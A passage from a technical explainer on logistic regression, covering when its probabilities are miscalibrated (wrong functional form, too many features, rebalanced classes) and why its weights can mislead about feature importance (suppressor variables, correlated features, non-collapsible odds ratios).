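Logistic regression fits every weight by minimising log loss, while Platt scaling fits only A and B that way. An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to the same held-out cases would therefore have a log loss on those cases no higher than the scaled SVM's, because its possible weights include those of the scaled SVM. On new data, either could do better. Platt scaling also doesn't match the totals for each feature, as logistic regression does, so its predictions for renters can be too low on average even when the overall total is right.

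Fitting the sigmoid requires labelled cases that were not used to train the SVM. If the lender holds back 30% of 1,000 loans, only 700 remain for fitting the weights. Cross-validation avoids this loss, but the lender must then train several SVMs, and the scores used to fit the sigmoid come from SVMs other than the final one.

Valid confidence intervals are harder to obtain. Software for one-variable logistic regression reports a standard error for A, say 0.2. Multiplying the resulting interval for −A, 1.41 to 2.19, by the SVM weight of 0.5 gives an odds ratio for missed payments between 2.02 and 2.99. But this treats the 0.5 as exact, although it is also an estimate. Even a feature of pure noise with an SVM weight of 0.01 would get an interval that excludes an odds ratio of 1, because the interval for −A excludes zero. A valid interval must include the uncertainty in both the SVM's weights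 and the sigmoid, which can be estimated by refitting both on many resampled datasets.

### How software does it now

Users of scikit-learn have long been able to get probabilities from its main SVM classifier, `SVC`, by setting `probability=True`. scikit-learn's June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), deprecate this option because it is not safe when several threads run at once, and schedule its removal for version 1.11. The recommended replacement is to wrap the SVM in a separate tool, `CalibratedClassifierCV`, with `ensemble=False`. As with the old option, cross-validation supplies the scores for fitting one sigmoid, and a single SVM trained on all the data makes the predictions.

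By default (`ensemble=True`), scikit-learn trains a separate SVM and sigmoid for each split of the data and averages their probabilities. According to the manual, this should be slightly more accurate. But an average of sigmoids with different weights is generally not a sigmoid of any one weighted sum, so the combined model has no single odds ratio for missed payments. A lender who wants to read the scaled weights as log-odds has to set `ensemble=False` and use the sigmoid rather than isotonic regression.

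## When are logistic regression's own probabilities wrong?

Logistic regression's own probabilities can be wrong, even though Platt scaling fixes an SVM by turning it into a logistic model. Minimizing log loss leads to the true probabilities under three conditions, any of which can fail: the model can represent those probabilities, it has enough data for its number of features, and new cases resemble the training data.

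### The wrong curve

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a sigmoid, which can't match these jumps.

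The best sigmoid is easy to find. By symmetry its constant is zero. With y coded as +1 or −1, the product m = yx is spread evenly from −1 to 3 in both classes, so with unlimited data the weight w minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−wm)) over that range. Setting the slope to zero gives

∫ m/(1 + e^(wm)) dm = 0, with m running from −1 to 3

and the solution is w ≈ 1.447.

| x | Prediction | True probability |
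|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| just below 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| just above 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The prediction is off by 0.12 on average. The balance property still holds, since predictions and outcomes both average 0.5. Neither more data nor Platt scaling would help, because the model already uses the best sigmoid. Isotonic regression could recover the staircase with enough held-out cases.

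A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here, and its log loss is 0.69. The fitted sigmoid has a log loss of 0.42, and the true staircase has 0.35. Minimising log loss therefore favours the sigmoid over the constant model, because the sigmoid distinguishes between cases even though it is miscalibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues also explain that, with a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs lowers the expected loss. An adjustment here is any rule that replaces one predicted probability with another without using the features again. Suppose that 60% of the cases with a prediction of 0.8 turn out positive. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 then lowers the loss. If every prediction already matches the observed rate among the cases that receive it, any replacement raises the loss.

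Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also proves an approximate version. This version allows only gradual adjustments, which shift the log-odds by at most 4 in either direction and change by at most one unit for each unit of the score. To define the calibration error, the paper multiplies each prediction error (outcome minus prediction) by a function of the prediction that varies gradually between −1 and 1, averages the results, and takes the largest average that any such function can produce. Unlike expected calibration error, this measure needs no bins. If the best gradual adjustment lowers the log loss by G, the calibration error is at most √(G/2), which has the same form as Mey and Loog's bound for a single forecast.

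Logistic regression can fail this test because its score has to be a weighted sum of the features. Training already accounts for stretching or shifting that sum, since the result is still a weighted sum, but the model can't represent a nonlinear adjustment. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because it can change the probability in any leaf without changing the rest of the tree. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks can also make such adjustments, using some of their layers. The restriction that allows this kind of miscalibration in logistic regression also gives each feature a single, readable weight.

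One remedy is to add features that make the score nonlinear in x, such as squares, splines (smooth curves) or the bins of a credit scorecard. With one indicator for each of the three ranges of x, logistic regression could match the staircase as closely as one likes. But x no longer has a single odds ratio once such features are added.

The two-uniforms example is artificial, and logistic regression was already well calibrated on real problems in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison. How much the wrong curve distorts the probabilities depends on the data, and a reliability diagram for held-out cases will usually show the distortion.

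### Too many features

When the log-odds really are a weighted sum of the features, a model with a few features and thousands of cases gives probabilities close to the true ones, and the remaining errors are about as likely to be too cautious as too confident. With many features, the probabilities tend to be too confident even if the log-odds have this form.

Errors in the weights make the probabilities wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent features and generated the labels from a known logistic model. About 95% of the true probabilities were between 0.011 and 0.989. The weights from unpenalised logistic regression clustered around 1.499 times their true values, as the paper's theory predicts, so an odds ratio that should be 2 becomes about 2.8. With ten cases per feature instead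 of five, the factor is 1.168 and the odds ratio becomes 2.25. Features coded 0, 1 or 2, like those in genetic studies, gave the same factor as normally distributed ones.

With many weights to adjust, a model can separate the training cases better than it would separate new ones, and log loss then favours larger scores. In the extreme case, a boundary separates the training classes perfectly, so the weights grow without limit and the predictions approach 0 and 1. Sur and Candès show that in large samples with two equally common classes, such a boundary almost certainly exists once there are more than half as many features as cases, even if every feature is noise. Fewer features are needed when they do predict the outcome.

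The usual standard errors are also too small. In a second simulation of the same size, the weight of a feature with no effect had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 10.8% of the time. Inflating every weight by the same factor doesn't change how the features rank, but this extra noise easily can.

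Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, worked out what this does to the probabilities. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and θ the angle between them. If the features are independent and standard normal, then among new cases with a fitted score of z, the true scores follow a normal curve with

mean = z × (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) × cos θ

standard deviation = ‖w*‖ × sin θ

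The true rate for these cases is the average of the sigmoid over that curve. In Sur and Candès's example with 800 features, the true weights have a length of 2.24 (scaled so that the length equals the standard deviation of the score), the fitted weights have a length of 3.97, and the angle is about 32 degrees. A prediction of 0.90, which is a score of 2.20, then shrinks in three steps:

1. The fitted weights are 1.77 times too long. Dividing by 1.77 gives a score of 1.24, or a probability of 0.78.
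2. They also point in the wrong direction. Multiplying by cos 32° gives a score of 1.05, or 0.74.
3. The true scores vary around 1.05 with a standard deviation of 1.20. The sigmoid flattens towards the top, so cases above the average gain less probability than cases below it lose. The average is 0.69.

The same calculation for other predictions gives:

| Prediction | True rate, 10 cases per feature | True rate, 5 cases per feature |
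|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Below one half the errors are reversed, so a prediction of 0.10 is too low.

Bai and colleagues prove that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level when the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together and d/n is small. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy is roughly proportional to d/n. In a simulation with n = 2,000 and d = 100, or 20 examples per feature, the model was overconfident across its whole range of predictions. When they varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25 in further simulations, the gap grew with the ratio and matched the theory almost exactly. They also found overconfidence in a five-class logistic regression trained on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each, although these data don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

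The lender from the earlier examples has 3 features and 1,000 loans, so d/n is 0.003 and this problem is of little concern. It is more of a concern for a hospital with hundreds of measurements per patient and a few thousand patients, where d/n is much larger.

### Shrinking the scores

The theorem doesn't cover penalised models. Bai and colleagues expect an L2 penalty to reduce the calibration error as long as it shortens the weight vector without turning it much further from the true direction. But they warn that the most accurate penalty may not give the best calibration. Tuning C for accuracy alone may therefore leave the probabilities less well calibrated than they could be.

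A penalty can also leave a lot of miscalibration behind. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, simulated an L2-penalised logistic regression with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 features, and its probabilities were still poor. They propose a correction called angular calibration. It divides the score by the length of the fitted weights and then computes

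p = average of σ(cos θ × score + sin θ × Z)

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the link that converts true scores of standard deviation 1 into probabilities. This is Bai and colleagues' calculation turned into a remedy, since each case receives the average true probability of all cases with the same score. If the fitted weights point in exactly the right direction, the noise term vanishes. If they are at right angles to the true weights, the score is worthless and everyone gets the overall rate.

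The true weights are unknown, so θ has to be estimated from the data. Li and Sur prove that it can be estimated when the features are normally distributed with known correlations, and that the corrected probabilities become calibrated as n and d grow in proportion. No other function of the same score comes closer to the true probabilities, measured by either squared error or the difference in expected log loss.

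They also prove that if the true link is a cumulative normal curve, which the sigmoid closely resembles, Platt scaling converges to the angular correction as the held-out set grows. In the simulation with 2,000 features, 100 held-out cases were too few to calibrate the model, but 20,000 were enough.

On real features, the estimate of the angle was unstable. Li and Sur therefore generated artificial labels for these datasets and gave their method the true angle. The expected calibration errors were:

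| Features from | Uncorrected | Angular, true angle | Platt, 100 cases | Platt, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Crime statistics | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.026 |

In real data, the true angle is unknown, and the method also requires the steepness of the link function. Platt scaling requires neither, so it is the practical choice for now. However, the model for the crime statistics had only 200 training cases, and someone with another 500 labelled cases might do better to train on most of them rather than reserve them all for calibration.

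These corrections repair the probabilities but not the odds ratios. In Sur and Candès's example with 800 features, the two need different rescalings. Multiplying the fitted weights by 1/1.499, or 0.67, makes them right on average, but Platt scaling would multiply them by only about 0.38 to make the probabilities right. The second factor is smaller because noise in the weights makes the scores noisy, and calibration has to correct for that too. A feature with a true odds ratio of 2 would have an odds ratio of 2.8 in the original model and about 1.5 in the calibrated model.

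Sur and Candès describe a way to correct the weights and their standard errors. The correction depends on how strongly the features together predict the outcome. To estimate this, they take smaller and smaller subsamples until a boundary separates the classes, which happens at a larger subsample size when the features are more predictive.

### Changed base rates

Even a model with the right form and plenty of data can give badly wrong probabilities if someone changed how common the positives are in its training data. This change is often deliberate. If only 10% of borrowers default, a model that predicts "will repay" for everyone is 90% accurate, and many practitioners see such imbalance as a problem to fix before training. They discard repayers at random (undersampling), duplicate defaulters (oversampling) or create artificial defaulters that lie between real ones (SMOTE) until the classes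 are equal in size.

As in a scorecard, a borrower's log-odds of default are the log-odds in the whole population plus the weight of evidence of the borrower's features. Including every defaulter nine times changes the first part from ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, to zero. It doesn't affect the second part. If the logistic model is correct, its weights therefore stay the same apart from sampling error, and its constant rises by 2.20. To undo this, one computes

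corrected log-odds = z + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(τ/(1 − τ))

where π is the real rate of positives and τ is the rate in the training data. With π = 0.1 and τ = 0.5:

| Model trained on balanced classes | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |

A lender who refuses anyone with a probability above 0.2 would have to raise the threshold to 0.69 for the uncorrected model. Otherwise, the lender would turn away many applicants whose real risk is only 3%.

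Class weights have the same effect. If the lender multiplies the loss for each defaulter by 9, the best prediction for a group with a default rate of q has odds of 9q/(1 − q), so a rate of 10% becomes a prediction of 50%. In scikit-learn, the option `class_weight='balanced'` sets such weights automatically. A user on the project's mailing list thought the option calibrated the probabilities. Yurchak (2020), in *imbalanced datasets return uncalibrated predictions*, replied that, as far as he knew, logistic regression is well calibrated on imbalanced data and the option makes it uncalibrated.

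Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured how much balancing distorts the probabilities in a medical example. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, of whom 20% had cancer. Their logistic regressions predicted cancer from age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths in it. To check the constant, they fitted a correction to the predicted log-odds of the test cases. The ideal correction is zero, and a negative one means that the predictions are too high. The correction was 0.06 for the model trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data. The formula above gives −1.44, since 19.2% of the women in the training data had cancer.

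Balancing did not make the models better at telling the two groups apart. At a threshold of 0.5, the original model found 31% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the benign tumours. The balanced models found around 70% of the cancers at that threshold and correctly classified about three quarters of the benign tumours. But the original model did about as well when van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered its threshold to 0.192.

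They also calculated the net benefit of using each model to choose patients for treatment, such as referral to a specialist centre. Net benefit counts the cancers found and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm, and this penalty increases with the threshold. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. Balancing again brought no general improvement in ranking patients by risk, and it usually made the probabilities worse. In three of the datasets with logistic regressions, the harm from oversampling is almost exactly what the formula predicts:

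| Outcome | Rate | Predicted correction | Correction, original data | Correction, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| Raised ketones | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 |
| Diabetes | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 |

For coronary artery disease, oversampling raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.089 to 0.201, compared with 0.099 for giving every patient the overall rate of 11.1%. A model for cardiovascular death doesn't fit the pattern, because it needed a correction of −3.30 without any resampling. Balancing the classes would require a similar correction at such a low death rate, so the model's training may have included class weights.

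Undersampling does further harm by discarding data. A lender with 1,000 loans and 100 defaults would keep only 200 loans, which multiplies d/n by five and makes overconfidence more likely. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also estimated the factor by which each model's log-odds should be multiplied to fit the test cases. It was 0.99 for the original ovarian cancer model and 0.85 after undersampling, so the undersampled model's predictions were too extreme, as expected with less data.

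The error is easy to correct. One can apply the formula or, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues did in their simulations, keep the scores fixed and refit only the constant on the original data. Few researchers seem to do either. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review from 2025, covered 167 models. Developers had corrected for class imbalance in 41 of them, but then adjusted only one of those back to the original rate. They had checked calibration for just 15 of the 167. Readers can seldom correct such a model themselves, because only 20 of the 106 regression-based models came with a complete equation. Some papers printed the odds ratios but left out the constant, so readers can see how each feature changes a patient's odds but can't calculate the patient's risk.

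Base rates also change without anyone resampling the data. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 10% to 20%. If defaulters and repayers each have the same characteristics as before, the same formula applies, and every borrower's odds of default grow by a factor of 2.25. The applicant with a 0.33 chance of default now has a 0.53 chance. But a recession may hit borrowers with high debts hardest, and then the weights are out of date as well. The lender would need data on recent loans to check whether this has happened.

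### How scikit-learn changed its wording

The scikit-learn manual is now more cautiously worded about calibration than it was in version 1.1, which stated that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default "as it directly optimizes Log loss". Błasiok and colleagues cite this earlier claim and reply that, in full generality, it is "just not true". The two-uniforms model minimises log loss but is still miscalibrated.

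By version 1.4.2, scikit-learn's documentation still used the phrase "by default" but gave a different reason. The new reason was that the logit link matches log loss, which leads to the balance property. This argument is better but supports a weaker conclusion, because the two-uniforms model also has the balance property.

The current scikit-learn manual replaces "by default" with "more likely" and adds conditions. It limits the balance property to unpenalised models, but the software applies an L2 penalty unless the user turns it off. The manual attributes logistic regression's strong results in its own comparison of classifiers to data from a linear mechanism that the model can represent and a penalty that was neither too strong nor too weak. The first condition rules out the wrong curve, and the second guards against overconfident and overcautious weights. The manual doesn't include class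 weights in its conditions, so a user who sets `class_weight='balanced'` can meet them all and still get a prediction of 0.5 for a borrower whose risk is 10%.

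## When does a weight mislead about which features matter?

A logistic regression can match the true log-odds exactly and still give a large weight to a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Calibration doesn't help, because the probabilities are already right. The mistake is to infer from the large weight that the feature is connected with the outcome.

### Features that cancel noise

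Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two sensors that record brain activity:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose one sensor, x₁, records a signal plus noise, and another, x₂, records only the noise. The signal shows which of two experimental conditions a person is in, and the noise could be the person's heartbeat. Since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as importance would conclude that the two sensors matter equally, but x₂ alone predicts the condition no better than chance. It is useful only for removing the heartbeat from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

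Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a medical case. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. They assume that

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the size of the breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. Subtracting 0.4 × carbohydrates from the glucose reading leaves a normal curve centred on 85 for healthy patients and on 125 for diabetic ones. The curves are equally wide, so Bayes' rule gives log-odds that are linear in the two features:

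log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.40 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

With enough data, logistic regression would find these weights. If carbohydrates are in grams, ten more grams multiply the predicted odds of diabetes by e^(−1.6), or 0.20. The weight is negative because a big breakfast is another possible reason for a high glucose reading, but a careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. At a glucose level of 125, the model gives a patient who ate 30 grams an 81% chance of diabetes and a patient who ate 60 grams a 3% chance.

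### From weights to patterns

To find out which features contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose the signal and the noise in the sensor example are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The multiplication gives

x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

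The result, which they call an activation pattern, correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

This works because it reverses the direction of the model. A classifier computes a score from the features, whereas the pattern describes how strongly that score appears in each feature:

x_j = a_j × score + remainder

The remainder is uncorrelated with the score, so a_j equals the covariance of x_j with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives all these covariances at once. In the diabetes model, the pattern is 2.5 for glucose and 0 for carbohydrates. On average, patients whose log-odds are one unit higher have glucose readings 2.5 higher but eat the same amount of carbohydrates at breakfast.

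The pattern and the weights have the same relative sizes only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that the features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and the same is probably true of most credit files.

The pattern has the drawback of describing one feature at a time. Haufe and colleagues show that for a model fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the outcome, which one could compute without fitting a model. Something similar holds for unpenalised logistic regression. Its predicted and observed totals match for every feature, so on the training data each feature has the same covariance with the predicted probability as with the outcome.

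Martin and Haufe object that looking at features separately can miss important ones. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin is related to the outcome on its own, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore modify Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, by treating the other features as if someone had set them artificially. If someone sets a patient's glucose this way, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit for explaining it. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone generally can't provide.

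### How far off can the weights be?

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the suppressor, x₂, gets twice the weight of x₁, the only informative feature. The two classes have average values of 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and the same average on x₂, and the noise in the two features is negatively correlated. Because x₂ varies little, standardising the features makes x₁'s weight larger than x₂'s, but only by a factor of about 2.3.

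A suppressor can still rank first after standardising. Suppose x₁ and x₂ contain the same signal and the same noise, plus small separate errors, and x₃, the suppressor, contains only the noise. The best weights are in the ratio 1, 1 and −2, because x₃ has to cancel the noise from both x₁ and x₂. If the signal and the noise have equal variances, the standardised weights are in the ratio of about 1.4, 1.4 and −2, so x₃ has the largest weight in absolute value.

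Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger distracting signal appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases, fitted logistic regressions, and measured how closely the weights and the activation patterns correlated with the true pattern of the signal:

| Logistic regression | Correlation with the true pattern |
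|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns, all versions | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but all the models still gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights barely changed from one dataset to the next, and Haufe and colleagues note that a statistical test would find them significantly different from zero. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't protect against mistaking a suppressor for signal, because the suppressor's weight isn't zero and more data only estimate it more precisely.

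The distractor in this simulation was six times as strong as the signal, so the correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 are not typical of weights in general. They do show that a model can fit accurately even when its weights misrepresent which features carry the signal.

### Other explanation methods have the same problem

Many explainable AI (XAI) methods, which are used to explain complex models, also assign importance to suppressors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested a range of them on logistic regressions, using small synthetic images with the same arrangement of signal and distractor. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class. They scored each method by how often it ranked a related pixel above an unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5.

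Activation patterns scored almost perfectly when the signal was strong. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, levelled off at around 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions get. SHAP did moderately well. This comparison favours activation patterns because it defines importance as the property they measure.

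In a later paper, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out why the methods behave this way. They considered two features whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, with the signal only in x₁. The best guess of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is (c × s₁/s₂) × x₂. The best classifier subtracts this guess, so

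w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be arbitrarily large if x₂ varies little. The common methods then credit x₂ for different reasons:

- SHAP contributions in their usual form are proportional to the weights, so in the diabetes model a breakfast 30 grams above average contributes −4.8 to the log-odds.
- Shuffling x₂ destroys its match with the noise in x₁. The classifier then subtracts the wrong noise, and its error rises by twice as much as if the weight had been set to zero.
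- A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change in the features that would reverse the decision. For the score x₁ − x₂, that means changing both features by the same amount.

Methods that use the correlations between features, such as activation patterns, can avoid the problem, but not all do. A version of SHAP that accounts for these correlations also assigns importance to the suppressor.

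The same formula can produce odd reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose card balances rise towards the end of each pay cycle, and a lender records both the balance and the days since payday. The model would subtract the effect of the pay cycle from the balance, so someone who applied just after payday might receive a letter that lists the date as a reason. The letter would describe the calculation correctly, even though the date reveals nothing about the applicant's ability to repay.

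Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the remedy to models that aren't linear. They first approximate the model near one case with a linear formula. They then compute how each feature varies with that formula's output among similar training cases. One of their examples has two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and the outcome depends on whether the signals have the same sign:

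x₁ = s₁ + noise, x₂ = s₂ − noise, x₃ = noise

The best classifier uses the product s₁s₂, where s₁ = x₁ − x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃. The slope of this product in x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero, so LIME and SHAP both assign importance to x₃. The new method gives x₃ almost no importance.

In tests on larger synthetic images, the method beat the other explanation methods. But when the shapes moved and rotated and the background noise was correlated, simple edge detectors did about as well or better, even though they don't use the model. The method also needs enough training cases like the one it explains.

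### What the model computes and what the data contain

The weights are still correct. For each additional gram of carbohydrates at the same glucose reading, the diabetes model lowers the log-odds by exactly 0.16, and the actual log-odds among the patients are lower by the same amount. Leaving carbohydrates out of the model would raise the share of wrong diagnoses from 1.5% to 5.0%. Breakfast therefore matters a great deal for predicting diabetes from this test, even though breakfast and diabetes are unrelated.

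Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the outcome. In a linear model, every feature with a non-zero weight influences the predictions, including suppressors, which are not themselves related to the outcome. They argue that people who see an "important" feature will assume it is related to the outcome, though their experiments tested explanation methods, not people.

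This distinction helps settle a dispute about whether linear models are interpretable. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation added to a complex model afterwards can misrepresent what the model computes. A sufficiently simple model doesn't need such an explanation, because people can follow its calculation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously unless we know how its training data arose.

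Suppressors don't weaken Rudin's argument, which is about how a model reaches a prediction. A doctor can still check the diabetes model's arithmetic, notice a mistyped breakfast entry and correct the result. But Haufe is right that the weights can mislead about the world, so a researcher looking for causes of diabetes should not start with the feature whose weight is −0.16.

Some users need to know both whether a model uses a feature and whether that feature is itself related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a marker whose normal level differs between them. An accurate model would correct for this difference by giving sex a non-zero weight. An auditor who saw that weight might suspect discrimination and have the feature removed. The model would then overestimate the risk for the sex with the higher normal level and underestimate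 it for the other.

A similar ambiguity arises when a model uses a feature that it seemingly shouldn't, such as a watermark on an image. The model may have learned a shortcut, which fails once watermarks are no longer associated with one class. Or it may subtract the watermark because the watermark obscures something relevant. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that importance scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, and that a model that only suppresses the watermark does not necessarily get worse on images without one. Testing the model on such images would be more informative than inspecting its weights.

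Haufe and his co-authors concede that simple models can make some interpretations easier. A model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate, though any of them could still be a suppressor.

### Features that overlap

Even if every feature is related to the outcome, the weights can misrank them when two features measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the lender adds late card payments to a model that already contains missed loan payments. All features are standardised, the two payment features have a correlation of 0.95, and neither is correlated with the debt ratio. If the payment features were exact copies, the predictions would depend only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 would give the same predictions as 0.3 and 0.3.

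The penalty then decides how to divide the sum. The L2 penalty is proportional to 0.26 for the uneven split and 0.18 for the even one, so it prefers to share the weight equally. The L1 penalty is the same for both splits. With near-copies, it usually keeps whichever feature happens to predict slightly better in the sample and often drops the other. Leaving aside how much each penalty shrinks the total, the lender could end up with any of these models:

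| Model | Missed payments | Late card payments | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| L1 penalty, one sample | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| L1 penalty, another sample | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Missed payments rank first in one model and last in another. Yet the log-odds from the two L1 models typically differ by only about 0.19, which changes a probability by less than five percentage points. Test accuracy would hardly help the lender choose between them. With the L2 penalty, the debt ratio has the largest weight, even though payment history as a whole has more influence on the predictions.

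Without a penalty, the way the weight is split between two correlated features depends on chance. A correlation of 0.95 makes the confidence interval for each weight roughly three times as wide as it would be if the features were uncorrelated. One weight can even turn negative, so that late payments seem to lower the predicted risk. The data determine the sum of the two weights about six times as precisely as the difference between them.

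The lender can deal with this by treating the two features as a group and adding their contributions. The standard deviation of the combined contribution is about 0.6 in all three models, compared with 0.45 for the debt ratio. Activation patterns are also stable. Both payment features have a covariance with the score of between 0.57 and 0.60 in every model, including the feature that the L1 penalty dropped. But unlike the L1 weights, activation patterns don't show that the lender could stop collecting one of the two features with almost no loss in predictive performance.

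### Odds ratios change when an unrelated feature is added

A feature's odds ratio can change when the model gains a second feature, even one unrelated to the first. This change is easy to mistake for confounding. Suppose half of the borrowers are employees and half are self-employed, and that missing a payment is equally common in both groups. A missed payment raises the risk of default from 0.2 to 0.5 among employees, and from 0.5 to 0.8 among the self-employed. The odds go from 0.25 to 1 for employees and from 1 to 4 for the self-employed, so the odds ratio is 4 in both groups.

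A model without employment status sees only the averages, 0.35 and 0.65. The odds ratio is then

(0.65/0.35) / (0.35/0.65) = 3.45

This isn't confounding, because employment status has no connection with missed payments. For comparison, suppose that 80% of the borrowers who missed a payment are self-employed, but only 20% of the others are. The model without employment status then blames missed payments for part of the risk of self-employment:

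| Comparison | Odds ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within each group | 4 | 0.30 |
| Groups combined, missed payments equally common | 3.45 | 0.30 |
| Groups combined, missed payments more common among the self-employed | 8.10 | 0.48 |

Confounding distorts both measures. Without confounding, combining groups changes only the odds ratio. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because, when groups share the same odds ratio, the combined one is closer to 1.

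Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, a paper for sociologists, explains the effect through the random noise that, together with the weighted sum, decides whether an outcome is positive. Logistic regression can't measure the size of this noise, so it fixes the variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, and expresses the weights on that scale. If the model omits a feature, its influence becomes part of the noise. The fixed variance then has to cover more, and all the other weights shrink by a factor of roughly

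√(3.29 / (3.29 + variance of the omitted part))

Employment status shifts the log-odds by 1.39 between two equal groups, so its contribution has a variance of 0.48. The formula predicts that the odds ratio will fall from 4 to about 3.65. The exact value is lower, at 3.45, because the omitted feature takes only two values and so isn't distributed like the noise the formula assumes.

Like Norton and colleagues, Mood warns against comparing odds ratios between models or samples, and also between groups or years. For example, one bank might lend only to employees, while half of another bank's borrowers are employees. The same model, with missed payments as its only feature, could give an odds ratio of 4 at the first bank and 3.45 at the second. An analyst might conclude that missed payments are a weaker warning sign at the second bank, but a missed payment raises the risk by 30 percentage points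 at both.

If an odds ratio grows when a feature is added, that is therefore weak evidence that leaving the feature out had hidden an effect. The ratio may have grown only because the new feature predicts the outcome well.

### The weights of control variables are not effects

Researchers often fit a logistic regression to estimate the effect of one feature and include others only as controls. They then print all the odds ratios in one table, which can lead readers to interpret every row the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013) call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which epidemiologists usually report such results.

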